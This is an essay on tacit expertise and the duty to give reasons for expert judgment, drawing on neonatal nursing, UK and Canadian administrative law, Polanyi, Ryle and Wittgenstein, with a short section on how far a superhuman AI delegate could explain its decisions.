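# Tacit expertise and the limits of giving reasons for expert judgment

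## Expert judgment and the duty to give reasons

Tacit expertise is skill at judging particular cases that goes beyond what the expert can put into words. A well-known example comes from neonatal intensive care, the hospital care of premature and very sick newborns. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes experienced nurses who could look at a baby and sense that a dangerous infection was beginning before any blood test showed it. The nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers identified the cues they relied on only by questioning them closely about particular incidents.

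The nurse's silence matters more because a doctor usually has to order the treatment and will want to know why. Outside hospitals, the law often requires reasons. A judge has to explain a ruling, a planning committee may have to explain why it let someone build on protected land, and a surgeon whose patient came to harm may have to defend the operation in court. All of them rely on trained judgment. How well their reasons match that judgment is an old question, and it comes up in a sharper form when people consider handing such decisions to AI systems.

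An expert judgment here means a trained person's conclusion about a particular case that no stated rule settles. Deciding that a baby with a particular history is falling ill is an expert judgment, but reading a thermometer is not, even when a consultant does it. Such a decision draws largely on what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which guides what a person does or judges but which the person cannot fully state.

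Chess players have ratings, but in most other fields, as Kahneman and Klein explain, researchers identify experts by their record of good outcomes or, most often, by their colleagues' opinions. A fire captain, for example, counts as an expert if other firefighters believe that a fire would have spread less with that captain in charge. Neither test measures how well people explain their judgments, so giving good reasons is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing.

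"Reason" also has two meanings here. An operative reason is a consideration that moved the person who decided. A justifying reason is one that supports the decision, whether or not anyone thought of it at the time. A positive blood test would justify treating the baby, but it could not have moved a nurse who noticed the infection before the result came back.

The difference mattered in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*, a planning case that the UK Supreme Court decided in 2017. A council committee had approved a large development that would harm an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty, a protected landscape. The council's own officers had recommended approving it with fewer houses, and with legal conditions to ensure that the promised hotel and conference centre were built. The committee dropped both safeguards. Its minutes recorded a worry that limiting the number of houses could make the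 scheme unviable, but not why members disbelieved their advisers, who thought the scheme could survive the limit and might even do better under it. The council argued that it could supply its reasons afterwards. The judges refused, and noted that nobody had tried to write them in three years, which perhaps showed how hard it was to reconstruct the committee's operative reasons from the minutes. A competent planning lawyer could no doubt have written some justifying reasons quickly.

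A duty to give reasons is a legal or professional obligation to state the grounds of a decision to those it affects or to a reviewer. Public authorities in England have no general duty to give reasons at common law (the law that judges develop case by case), though fairness may require them in some circumstances. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar position in *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), saying that officials do not owe reasons for every decision. They tend to owe written reasons where the people affected have a right to take part in the process, where an unfavourable decision would seriously affect an individual, or where there is a right of appeal.

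Where the duty applies, the decision-maker must give adequate reasons, meaning reasons full enough for their purpose, such as an appeal. *Public bodies reasoning must leave no room for genuine doubt* (2018), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, gives the test from the Dover case, which is that no genuine doubt should remain about what the body decided and why. This standard demands a high degree of clarity, but it doesn't require anything close to a complete account of how the body reached its decision.

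The Dover judgment also allows councillors to go against their officers' advice only on grounds that are "capable of articulation" and that the public can examine. The judges saw nothing novel or unduly burdensome in this. They are probably right about a councillor weighing houses against a landscape, but it is much less clear that the same would be true for the nurse.

### What reason-giving is for

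Judges have defended these duties on several grounds, and the grounds do not all require the same thing of a reason.

Decision-makers themselves can benefit from having to give reasons. In *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), Mr Justice Sedley observed that giving reasons may concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions. The Canadian judges in *Vavilov* made the same point in a passage highlighted by the commentary *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov*. They wrote that officials who have to draft reasons examine their own thinking more carefully, and they borrowed the phrase "the discipline of reasons" for this effect. In principle, drafting reasons could help even if nobody read them, provided that officials did it early enough to change the outcome. Accordingly, under the code of practice that the UK judges quoted in the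 Dover case, councillors who intend to go against their officers' advice should give their reasons before the vote.

An authority also owes reasons to the person affected by its decision. Sedley's list includes showing that person that the decision-maker addressed the issues conscientiously and how they reached the result. The UK judges tied this to the old principle that justice must be seen to be done, which they extended from courts to planning committees.

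Reasons also help people seek review of a decision, which is hard to do without knowing how the official reached it. The leading English authority is *Doody*, a 1993 case about prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary fixed the minimum term each would serve before the Parole Board considered release. Lord Mustill pointed out that a prisoner who knew only the facts of the crime and the length of the term had virtually no means of telling whether the decision had gone wrong. Written reasons have the same role in Canadian law. Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II* describes them as the main way officials show both the parties and the courts that a decision was reasonable.

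Finally, reasons guide later cases. A committee that overrides an important policy in effect tells future applicants something about what the policy means, which is partly why the UK judges thought such decisions call for public explanation.

A plausible rationalisation could partly satisfy the recipient of a decision and give later officials something to follow. But it hinders a reviewer looking for an error, because it conceals the reasoning that contains the error. So when experts cannot report their actual reasons, review suffers more than the other purposes of giving reasons.

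Some judges have doubted that the duty should be extended. Sedley held that a body does not act inherently unfairly by withholding its reasons, particularly when the decision is collective, since it can be artificial to state reasons on behalf of a group. In an earlier planning case, Lord Justice Sales worried that the duty might cause delay and deter public-spirited volunteers. An efficient council could perhaps avoid the delay, but Sedley's objection is more fundamental. The members of a committee's majority may reach a sound result for different reasons, and then no single statement of the committee's reasons would be true.

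### Four ways in which reasons fall short

An expert can judge well, owe reasons for the judgment and honestly try to give them, and the reasons can still fail to explain the judgment fully. It helps to ask why.

Experts may be unable to give reasons because they do not know what guided their judgment. The neonatal nurses were in this position when researchers first questioned them. In *Insight*, a talk on intuition and expertise, Klein (2011) says that such judgments feel like magic because they come from tacit knowledge, so people cannot trace their origins. Pressing the expert to try harder is a poor remedy, since Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately. An outsider has to uncover the reasons, for example through cognitive task analysis, which uses structured interviews about specific incidents to draw out cues that experts use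 but do not volunteer.

Such digging can recover a good deal. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015), a systematic review of research on general hospital wards, starts from the observation that nurses find their intuition hard to put into words. The reviewers nevertheless extracted 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry and grouped them under ten indicators. In seven of the studies, the worry came before the patient's vital signs worsened. One of the ten indicators, though, is "knowing without a rationale", which covers worry that nobody could explain.

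A limit of expression is different because the expert is aware of what matters but can only show it or point to it, not describe it in general words. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, listed the signs by which nurses recognise a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. The list includes "look of the infant" alongside signs that anyone could measure or look up, such as an increase in girth. A nurse who gives that look as a reason knows what prompted the alarm, but the phrase means little to a newcomer who has not yet seen babies with it and babies without it. Newcomers can learn to recognise it at the bedside with someone who already can, or by studying sets of contrasting cases. Militello found that many of the skills for spotting this disease early are missing from the textbooks and are passed on in person or come with experience.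 A court reading a written statement two years later mostly cannot learn them in these ways.

No finite set of stated rules or reasons also states how to apply each one, so an expert's explanation would be incomplete even with perfect self-knowledge and vocabulary. The law on reason-giving is an example. Critics complained that judges had left it uncertain which factors trigger the common-law duty to give reasons, and the UK Supreme Court replied in the Dover case that it would be wrong to be over-prescriptive. It described the typical cases and trusted councils to recognise others like them. In *Doody*, the judges had already called what fairness requires in a given case "essentially an intuitive judgment". So judges rely partly on intuition to decide when others must give reasons. Better interviews or a longer rulebook would not solve this, because someone would still have to work out how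 to apply each new rule. A stock of worked examples helps, together with someone who has the authority to decide the next case and someone else who can review the result.

The last limit is one of uptake, where the expert can state the reasons but the audience cannot follow or check them. A statistician might explain in full why a drug trial is unreliable, and a patient deciding whether to take the drug might be unable to tell that argument from a bad one. Since nothing is wrong with the reasons, the remedy lies with the audience, who can learn the subject, find a second statistician they trust, or ask for a simpler version. But a simpler version may leave out the step where the argument fails.

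Several of these limits can affect a single judgment. The nurse who at first could not explain the alarm (access) may find after a good interview that part of it was the baby's look (expression). No checklist drawn from the interview will settle whether a borderline sign counts in this particular baby (completeness), and a junior doctor may fail to follow even the part that the nurse can now state (uptake). People who mistake one limit for another waste their effort. More interviewing does little for a nurse who already knows that it was the look, and a longer document makes matters worse for a reader who could not follow the short one.

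None of the four is a sign that the judgment was good. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's subjective experience is not a reliable indicator of accuracy, and a bad hunch can be as hard to explain as a good one.

### The superhuman delegate

Human experts at least answer to other humans, some of whom are about as good at the job. This would not be true of a superhuman delegate, an AI system that outperforms all human experts in a field and that people have authorized to make decisions in it.

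The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of AI, in the book *Superintelligence*, helps to classify such a system. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that even an AI that held an office job and never tried to take over the world would be a sovereign. On a neonatal ward, an oracle would tell the doctor which babies are probably infected. A genie would get an order to deal with an outbreak, arrange the tests and treatment, and stop. A sovereign would run infection control year after year and decide for itself what needed doing.

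Of Bostrom's types, a superhuman delegate is most like a sovereign with authority only in its own field. But Bostrom thought the difference between genies and sovereigns was small, and that each type could more or less imitate the others. An oracle also becomes a delegate in practice once the people who consult it stop overruling it, and they may have good grounds to stop if its answers are reliably better than theirs.

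With an oracle, a person still decides, and can use the system's reasons to judge whether to accept its answer. For genies and sovereigns, Bostrom considered a preview, in which the system describes what it will do before doing it. This is something like a duty to give reasons before acting, but it is limited by how much a person can take in. The future is too large and complicated to describe fully in a short conversation, so the system would have to summarise. *Superintelligence 15* adds that if the system has misunderstood what people value, and does not know where it has gone wrong, it will not know which details to bring to their attention. Requiring a person to understand every decision fully before it took effect could make the process very slow and defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

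Two questions remain. The first is whether the reasons experts gave ever captured their judgment, or whether courts and professions settled for something less and called it adequate. The second is whether a superhuman delegate's competence would be even harder to put into words. Greater skill may leave more to explain, but some of the four limits could ease while others worsen. A machine might report on its own workings better than a nurse can, or researchers might read those workings from the outside, and either would ease the limit of access. Meanwhile, the gap between the machine's knowledge and its audience's could make the limit of uptake far worse. If human experts never gave a full account of their judgment, anyone who demands one from a machine also needs an argument for the higher standard.

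## Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge and its critics

Michael Polanyi was a chemist who turned to philosophy, and his theory of tacit knowledge began as an attempt to explain how scientists make discoveries. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he argued that no rule explains how a researcher finds a good idea to start from, and that there is no firm rule for deciding when the evidence has verified or refuted an answer. Scientists still guess right fairly often, and Polanyi thought this ability was an extension of ordinary eyesight. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and a scientist who sees a pattern in experimental results does something similar with harder material.

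### Two kinds of awareness

The theory rests on a distinction between focal awareness of what a person is attending to and subsidiary awareness of what the person relies on to attend to it. Polanyi (1965), in *The Structure of Consciousness*, illustrated the distinction with a stereoscope. The viewer looks at a different photograph with each eye, the two taken from points a few inches apart, and sees a single solid scene. The depth comes from tiny differences between the photographs, so the viewer must be seeing both, but only as they contribute to the scene. In Polanyi's phrase, the viewer attends *from* the photographs *to* the scene, which is their joint meaning.

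Some clues are marginal, meaning that people could observe them directly if they chose to. Others, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, are subliminal, and nobody can experience them directly. A simple experiment shows how we use marginal clues. If you move your finger back and forth while looking at it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, it seems to swell as it comes closer. Normally it would appear to stay the same size, but the paper hides the surroundings, which you use to judge its size without attending to them.

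Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, warned against equating subsidiary awareness with unconscious awareness. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body, yet could not state the principles that keep them upright. At the other extreme, the psychologist Ralph Hefferline and colleagues found that people could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel, which the researchers could observe only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. A skier asked for reasons has at least some experience to describe, but Hefferline's subjects could have learned what they were doing only from the instruments.

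Polanyi also held that focusing on the clues can destroy the skill. Pianists who concentrate on their fingers can paralyse themselves, and a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. The tightrope walker Blondin wrote that he would lose his balance at once if he thought directly about keeping it. Polanyi explained that a clue works only while a person uses it to attend to something else, so a person who focuses on the clue itself stops using it.

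This is hard to deny about any single moment, and is close to true by definition, but a pianist can still study the fingering on Monday and perform on Tuesday. Polanyi accepted this. He added that studying the separate movements in a skill can help in training, and that taking a whole apart deepens a person's understanding if they then put it back together. The example of the paralysed pianist is therefore a reason not to ask surgeons for explanations during an operation, but it doesn't excuse them from giving explanations the next day.

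### The bicycle, the face and the surgeon's map

Most cyclists cannot say how they stay upright, and some have quite wrong ideas about it. Polanyi supplied the missing rule. To correct a lean at angle *a*, the rider must steer into a curve on that side whose radius *r* is proportional to the square of the speed *v* divided by the angle:

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{a}$$

In *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, Wertheim (2007) equated the torques on the bicycle to derive R = v²/(g sin A), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and A is the angle of lean. The two formulas agree at small angles, because the sine of a small angle is close to the angle in radians. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second and leaning by about six degrees needs a curve with a radius of roughly 25 metres, or a quarter of that at half the speed.

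Nobody learns to ride by following the formula. A beginner can't measure the angle while falling, and the formula doesn't explain how to gauge it or how to move the handlebars. The cyclist's original ignorance of the formula is a limit of access, which a physicist can remove from outside. The remaining difficulty is partly a limit of completeness, since the rule does not state how to apply it, and partly a lack of practice. But Polanyi judged the formula by whether it could teach someone to ride, and a reviewer asks for something easier. An investigator who can't ride could still use the formula to work out why a cyclist fell.

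Faces are a better parallel to the nurse's judgment. Polanyi noted that almost any description of a person also fits millions of others, yet an acquaintance could tell that person from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time had witnesses choose the closest matches from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the composite picture was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated to identify his suspected accomplice from photographs but recognised him in a film of him walking. The main obstacle for a witness is a limit of expression, because the witness has seen the face clearly but lacks words for it. There is often a limit of access as well, because people cannot tell which features they recognised the face by.

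In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi gives the example of surgeons, who know how the organs fit together in three dimensions inside the body. He argued that if all bodies were identical, a student with a map made of a thousand thin cross-sections would have data that fully determined the arrangement of the organs, but would still not know the arrangement. He called the surgeon's knowledge ineffable.

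That seems too strong. If the slices come with their order and spacing, they express the arrangement, and the student's difficulty is in grasping it. Polanyi answered that nothing on the map shows the reader how to combine the slices, which would make the map incomplete too. Yet hospital software now combines scans into three-dimensional images by explicit procedures. A student still has to learn to see what the image shows, but that is no reason to call its content inexpressible.

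### The shock syllables

Polanyi wanted experimental evidence as well as examples, and found it in work by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, although they could not identify the syllables when questioned. Lazarus and McCleary called this subception. Polanyi saw it as a striking confirmation, because the subjects knew when to expect a shock but could not tell what made them expect it.

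The psychologist Charles Eriksen challenged the results in 1956, and Lazarus defended them. According to a footnote in Polanyi's 1966 paper, the dispute ended in 1960 when Eriksen confirmed the experiments and accepted them as evidence of subception. By contrast, Blake (2020), in *Reflections on Eriksen's seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness*, reports that Eriksen's 1960 essay found no convincing evidence that people can discriminate between stimuli too weak for them to report. Eriksen also doubted that the involuntary bodily responses researchers were comparing with verbal reports were any more sensitive. Polanyi at least overstated Eriksen's concession.

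One study that Eriksen discussed shows why he was cautious. Participants guessed at words they could not make out. A week later, they matched their guesses to the real words more often than expected by chance, apparently because they had unconsciously taken in the meanings. Eriksen and a colleague repeated the experiment and got the same result, but their control conditions, which included upside-down words, suggested that people had been using features such as the number of letters.

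Eriksen did grant the more modest claim that people constantly use cues that are strong enough to notice without being aware of using them, for instance when they judge depth. This claim is most of what Polanyi needed. Nurses and radiologists mostly work with cues of this kind. Polanyi himself observed that people could readily notice the shock syllables once someone had pointed them out. An experimenter can remove this kind of unawareness with a sentence, so subception in this form offers little support for the idea that there is knowledge nobody could ever state.

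### "A wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable"

Polanyi's boldest conclusion concerns all knowledge, including the kind in textbooks. He spread the argument over several papers, but it comes to this:

1. A statement, map or formula amounts to knowledge only for someone who understands it and can apply it.
2. Understanding and applying are skilled acts, in which people rely on clues that they are not attending to.
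3. Instructions for performing those acts would be further statements, which someone would have to understand and apply in turn.
4. Explicit knowledge therefore always depends on some understanding that the knower has not put into words.

Polanyi's example is a driving manual. Someone who has never seen a car can learn the text by heart, but must then match its words to pedals and levers, and practise until they no longer have to think about the text. Similarly, a definition of a physical thing ultimately relies on pointing to examples, and the learner has to work out for themselves what the examples have in common.

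The first premise is hard to reject. Replying to reviewers in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), the sociologist Harry Collins accepted its substance and objected only to the air of mystery around it. He had joked that wholly explicit knowledge could hardly be unthinkable, since he was thinking about it. Collins preferred to say that strings must be interpreted before they are meaningful. He used "string" to mean any physical thing with a pattern in it, such as ink on a page.

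The second premise is more vulnerable. Thornton (2020) points out in *Tacit knowledge second stab* that Polanyi needs two claims: that people always recognise a thing by means of something else, and that they never attend to that other thing when they do. Both look doubtful. When somebody recognises a patch of colour, there may be no other feature they recognise it by. Polanyi tried to cover such cases by allowing that people have subsidiary awareness of traces in their own brains, which Thornton finds implausible. And a man who recognises his own raincoat by the set of its shoulder may be attending to the shoulder, even if he doesn't know any tailoring terms to describe it.

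Even if all the premises hold, they show only that every explanation leaves something unsaid. It does not follow that there is some particular thing that every explanation must leave unsaid. Similarly, no photograph shows the exact spot from which it was taken, but a second photograph can show that spot. This limit of completeness applies equally to reading a thermometer, so it cannot explain why a nurse finds it harder to give reasons than a planning officer does.

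### Knowing how and knowing that

People often confuse tacit knowledge with what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called knowing how. Ryle rejected the view that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a proposition about how to do it. He argued that this view leads to an endless regress, and that people can show intelligence directly in what they do. On his account, knowing how to do something is more basic than knowing that something is the case.

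Ryle distinguished abilities from knowledge of facts, whereas Polanyi distinguished what people can tell from what they cannot. These distinctions divide knowledge differently. A sailor who knows how to tie a knot may also be able to describe every step, and a nurse who says that a baby is ill is stating a fact, even if the grounds for it are tacit. Polanyi also rejected Ryle's view that the mind is identical with its workings. He thought this confused the clues with the thing they mean, like saying that the word "table" is a table.

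Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their view, if someone knows how to ride a bicycle, there is some way of riding that they know is a way for them to ride. A non-cyclist could learn the same fact by watching a neighbour and thinking "that is a way for me to ride", so Stanley and Williamson added that the cyclist must grasp it in a practical manner. They also denied that people must separately consider a fact in order to use their knowledge of it. For example, people rarely tell themselves how a door opens before they turn the handle.

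A follower of Ryle may suspect that the "practical manner" reintroduces the ability under another name. But the dispute makes less difference than one might expect to anyone who has to give reasons. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that the cyclist knows a fact, the cyclist can't put it in writing if they can identify the way of riding only as "this way".

### Collins's three kinds

Polanyi used the word "tacit" so freely that one sympathetic scholar, whom Thornton quotes, listed nine sorts of thing it covered, from bodily processes to grammar. Collins tried to bring some order to this in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* by distinguishing three kinds of tacit knowledge. The physician Stephen Henry, who reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society's journal, illustrated each kind with examples from medical consultations.

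| Kind | Why people have not stated it | Henry's example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody noticed it, asked about it or chose to tell it | A doctor running late misses a patient's annoyance |
| Somatic | The human body and brain have limited powers | A patient cannot sense the changes in antibodies that bring on a rash |
| Collective | It depends on social judgments that vary with context | A doctor decides whether a mark is a rash, a bruise or a burn before choosing a diagnostic procedure |

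Collins wrote that relational knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". It goes unstated when people keep secrets or when an expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Collins thought that anyone could make this kind explicit, at least a bit at a time, and that scientists could in principle do the same for somatic knowledge. He saw no way to make collective knowledge explicit with our current understanding, though he allowed that a future genius might find one.

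Henry had some evidence that much unspoken knowledge could be put into words. He and his colleagues filmed routine appointments, then interviewed the doctors and patients while playing the recordings back to them. Most of their comments concerned things they had not noticed at the time. This evidence is rough, because Henry sorted the comments into Collins's categories only after the study was mostly finished, but it fits with the success of cognitive task analysis among nurses. Collins also noted that all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them. A doctor who sincerely reports that a judgment is beyond words therefore cannot tell whether a better question would have drawn out an explanation.

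The division is least secure when applied to machines. Collins counted building a machine that performs a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit. Henry doubted that any machine could reliably identify a rash that kept changing its shape and place. Image-recognition systems that learn from photographs have made that doubt look premature, but they also pose a problem for Collins's scheme. Such a system can learn to recognise a rash even if no one, including its builders, can write down which features it uses, so the task is mechanised without the knowledge becoming any easier to state.

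### Showing instead of telling

Thornton argues that a theory of tacit knowledge has to explain both why it is tacit and why it is knowledge. If nobody can express it at all, it is unclear what the expert knows, and if somebody can state it fully, it is no longer tacit. Thornton and the philosopher Neil Gascoigne answer that people can articulate tacit knowledge by demonstrating it in practice, but not in general words that work outside the situation.

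A cook making béchamel sauce by eye, for example, understands in general terms what heat, stirring and dilution do, and knows that too much milk will leave the sauce permanently thin, but cannot give a measure for when to stop. At the stove, though, the cook can say "that degree of stiffness" and "that much more milk", and these phrases mean something definite to someone watching, provided that the watcher can see the general rule in a few particular cases. This limit on what can be expressed explains why "look of the infant" is a real reason at the cotside but nearly useless in a file.

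Chick-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into male and female, are a favourite example of experts who supposedly cannot explain their judgments. But a history of the trade that Thornton cites describes the theory as simple, since it concerns visible differences in the genitals, and trainees often learned from diagrams that they later stopped needing. The difficulty was in judging immediately, before handling altered the cue. Chick-sexers reach 95 per cent accuracy after four to six weeks of instruction and practice, and 98 per cent after some years, at more than a thousand chicks an hour. An inspector could have learned what they look for without ever matching their speed.

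Thornton's account is the most useful one discussed here for thinking about reasons, because it suggests what to do when experts cannot put their reasons into words. A tribunal could watch a film or examine contrasting cases with an expert present to point things out. The choice of medium would matter, as it did for Fuchs. But this approach works only if experts know what to point at. The nurses did not know at first, so Polanyi's description still fits them better.

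### What Polanyi established

Polanyi's examples, even the cyclist alone, establish that people can perform a skill or recognise a thing reliably without being able to say how. He also gave good reasons to think that every statement relies on a reader who already understands a great deal.

Polanyi went much further, asserting that skills, faces, tools, language and scientific discovery all share one structure and are variants of a single process in the organism. In *Tacit Knowing*, he wrote that he believed this could be shown, but that it was beyond the scope of the paper. He also maintained that any analysis of a skill into its movements must be incomplete, because a learner who has practised every fragment still has to discover the knack of combining them. That shows that a list of movements is a poor way to teach a skill. He didn't address whether the list leaves out anything a reviewer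 would need.

The largest gap concerns reliability. A footnote in the same paper sets aside the question of where tacit judgment gets its power to reach the truth. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that Polanyi's position led to relativism and irrationalism, as the historians Struan Jacobs and Phil Mullins note in an abstract that the Polanyi Society reprinted. Polanyi never claimed that tacit judgments were infallible, and one of his own examples shows how badly they can go wrong. In a trick room designed by the psychologist Adelbert Ames, a small boy in one corner looks taller than a grown man in another, because the room is skewed in a way the viewer does not notice. Polanyi classed this as mistaken tacit knowing. Explaining the trick does not usually dispel the illusion, though tapping the walls with a stick can. Anyone who doubts the viewer's judgment can also measure the boy, without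 the viewer having to identify any clues first.

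## Why rules cannot state all the conditions of their own use

Four writers before Polanyi argued, much as he did, that explicit knowledge depends on something unstated. Their argument is shorter and doesn't need his theory of clues. They pointed out that a person has to know how to apply a rule, and that stating this know-how as a further rule only starts a regress.

### From Kant to Wittgenstein

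In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant defined judgment as the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a given rule. He argued that logic cannot supply general instructions for doing this, because the instructions would themselves be rules, and applying them would again take judgment. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can exercise but cannot teach. A physician, a judge or a statesman might know the rules well enough to teach them thoroughly and still blunder in applying them. (The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later made a similar point, writing that general propositions do not decide concrete cases.) Kant attributed such blunders either to a lack of natural judgment, for which he knew no remedy, or to too little practice with examples and real cases.

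The argument shows that rules cannot state all the conditions of their own use, but it does not show that the judgment needed to apply them is an inborn gift. Kant's own remark about practice suggests that people acquire a good deal of this judgment. So does the case of the neonatal nurses, who learned from colleagues at the bedside how to recognise a sick baby.

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), found a regress even where nobody has any trouble classifying the case. Achilles and a tortoise discuss a short argument from Euclid:

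- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows. So Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C once Achilles has written it down, but does not yet accept that Z follows from A, B and C. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

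Every line in Achilles' notebook is clear, but the Tortoise never draws the conclusion, and an extra premise only gives it one more thing to draw the conclusion from. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Carroll received no response to the piece in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, retold the story with a dull pupil in place of the Tortoise and said he knew of no successful attempt to solve the puzzle. His own view was that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make inferences that conform to it, not having an extra piece of information. The same reasoning lies behind his regress argument, mentioned earlier, against the doctrine that intelligent action must start with considering a proposition. People can consider a proposition well or badly,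 and if doing it well required an earlier act of considering, no intelligent act could ever begin. The doctrine also leaves a gap between considering a maxim and acting on it. Anything that bridged the gap would have to both think and act, so under the doctrine it would divide into a thinking part and an acting part, which would need something else to join them.

Ryle's example is a stupid chess player who learns by heart every maxim a clever opponent can think of. The player may still fail to recall the right maxim when it matters, or recall it and not see how to apply it. The example is convincing for maxims that people consciously rehearse, but less so for knowledge they never rehearse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* cautions against treating Ryle's regress argument as a refutation of the modern view that people's actions are intelligent because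 of unspoken states of grasping propositions.

Carroll and Ryle assumed that everyone knows what the rule means. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked what determines its meaning. Nothing on a signpost explains whether to walk the way its finger points or the opposite way. A table of words and pictures might come with arrows showing how to read across it, but someone could misread the arrows. Kant had made an exception for mathematics, which he thought could specify in advance the cases its rules cover, but Wittgenstein's main example is arithmetical. Someone told to keep adding two should write 1002 after 1000, but if they need an interpretation of the order to know this, they will need another interpretation to understand the first. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp by following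 the rule in actual cases. Training and custom make this possible. A person who has run out of justifications can only say, "This is simply what I do."

### The argument they share

Stripped of its examples, the argument goes like this:

1. A stated rule or reason guides someone's judgment of a case only if that person applies it to the case.
2. Having the statement is not enough for applying it, because a person can have the statement and still misapply it or not apply it at all.
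3. A statement of how to apply it is one more statement, so the first two premises hold for that statement too.
4. Nobody can state or consult infinitely many rules.
5. Therefore, whenever someone succeeds in applying a rule, at some point they apply one without a further stated rule for doing so.
6. Therefore, no finite set of stated reasons includes everything that a person needs in order to apply it.

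The four writers give different grounds for the second premise. A nurse might memorise a rule for referring patients and still fail to see that it covers a particular patient, which is Kant's worry. In a case like Carroll's, the nurse would agree that the rule covers the patient but still not conclude that a referral is due. Like Ryle's chess player, the nurse might remember the rule too late. Wittgenstein's worry is that the nurse might take "refer" to mean something else.

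Suppose a clinic's rule is "refer any feverish child who looks seriously ill", and a new nurse asks what "looks seriously ill" means. The clinic adds that it applies if the child is very pale, struggling to breathe or unusually drowsy. That helps, but the nurse then sees a two-year-old at three in the morning and asks how drowsy is unusual. The clinic adds that a child is unusually drowsy if they do not respond normally to a parent. This child turns away from its mother and whimpers, which could be illness or bad temper. The clinic explains that a normal response is one a healthy child of the same age would give at that hour. The nurse now needs a rule for how healthy two-year-olds respond when woken in the night, though someone who has seen enough of them can judge this more quickly without one.

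Each round still did some good, because two nurses with the longer rule would probably disagree about fewer children than two with the original. Wittgenstein allowed for this when he wrote that a signpost sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes doesn't, and that whether it does is an empirical matter. The clinic could remove nearly all the disagreement by referring every child with a temperature above 39°C, but it would then send home a gravely ill child at 38.5°C. The regress is endless for both rules, so the clinic can't use it to choose between them.

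### Whether a computer escapes

A program that flags every temperature above 39°C does not look up a rule for comparing two numbers. Its processor compares them because engineers built it to. The program looks like a counterexample to the regress, since it applies a rule without using a further rule to apply it.

In fact, the computer example illustrates the fifth step, that rules get applied without further rules. The text of the program does not include the process that carries it out, and a printed copy would not flag anyone. Programmers avoid Carroll's problem in the same way. A program that proves theorems can store A and B as data, but it must eventually run a procedure that draws conclusions from them. The example does show, however, that the regress can end without human understanding.

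A computer's log of every operation it performed would not be a complete set of reasons, contrary to a stronger form of the objection. Wittgenstein distinguished what causes someone to follow a rule as they do from what justifies it. The log would record causes without giving grounds for choosing 39°C, and a faulty processor could produce an equally complete one. Wittgenstein noticed that people talk as if a machine's movements were all contained in it from the start, forgetting that its parts may bend, break or melt. To decide that an output was a fault, an engineer needs a standard for what the machine should have done, and must also understand the log.

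### Answering the doubts that people have

The best reply to the regress accepts every step of the argument but denies that much follows from it. Wittgenstein wrote that an explanation serves to remove or prevent a misunderstanding, but not every misunderstanding that someone could imagine. If a speaker explains that "Moses" means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, a listener could ask what "Egypt" means, but that possibility does not make the explanation defective. Similarly, a person could check for an abyss behind the front door each time before stepping out, and might one day find one, but that gives nobody else a reason to doubt the ground outside.

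On this default-and-challenge view, a reason stands until someone gives a ground for doubting it, and then whoever gave the reason has to answer that particular doubt. The Tortoise never gives such a ground. It is willing to write things down, but it does not suspect that A, B or the step to Z is mistaken. A parent who asks a nurse what "pale" means, and then what each word of the answer means, has likewise given no ground for doubt. If the parent points out that the baby's skin is always that colour, however, the doubt is genuine, and the nurse should either answer it or reconsider. The test for adequate reasons in the Dover case is similarly concerned only with genuine doubt.

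The weakness of this view is that it depends on somebody being able to raise the right doubt. A frightened parent may not know that skin colour varies in ways that matter, and so may accept a poor reason without complaint. Their silence is weak evidence that the reason was adequate. A professional reviewer who knows enough to ask can partly make up for this.

### Kripke's sceptic

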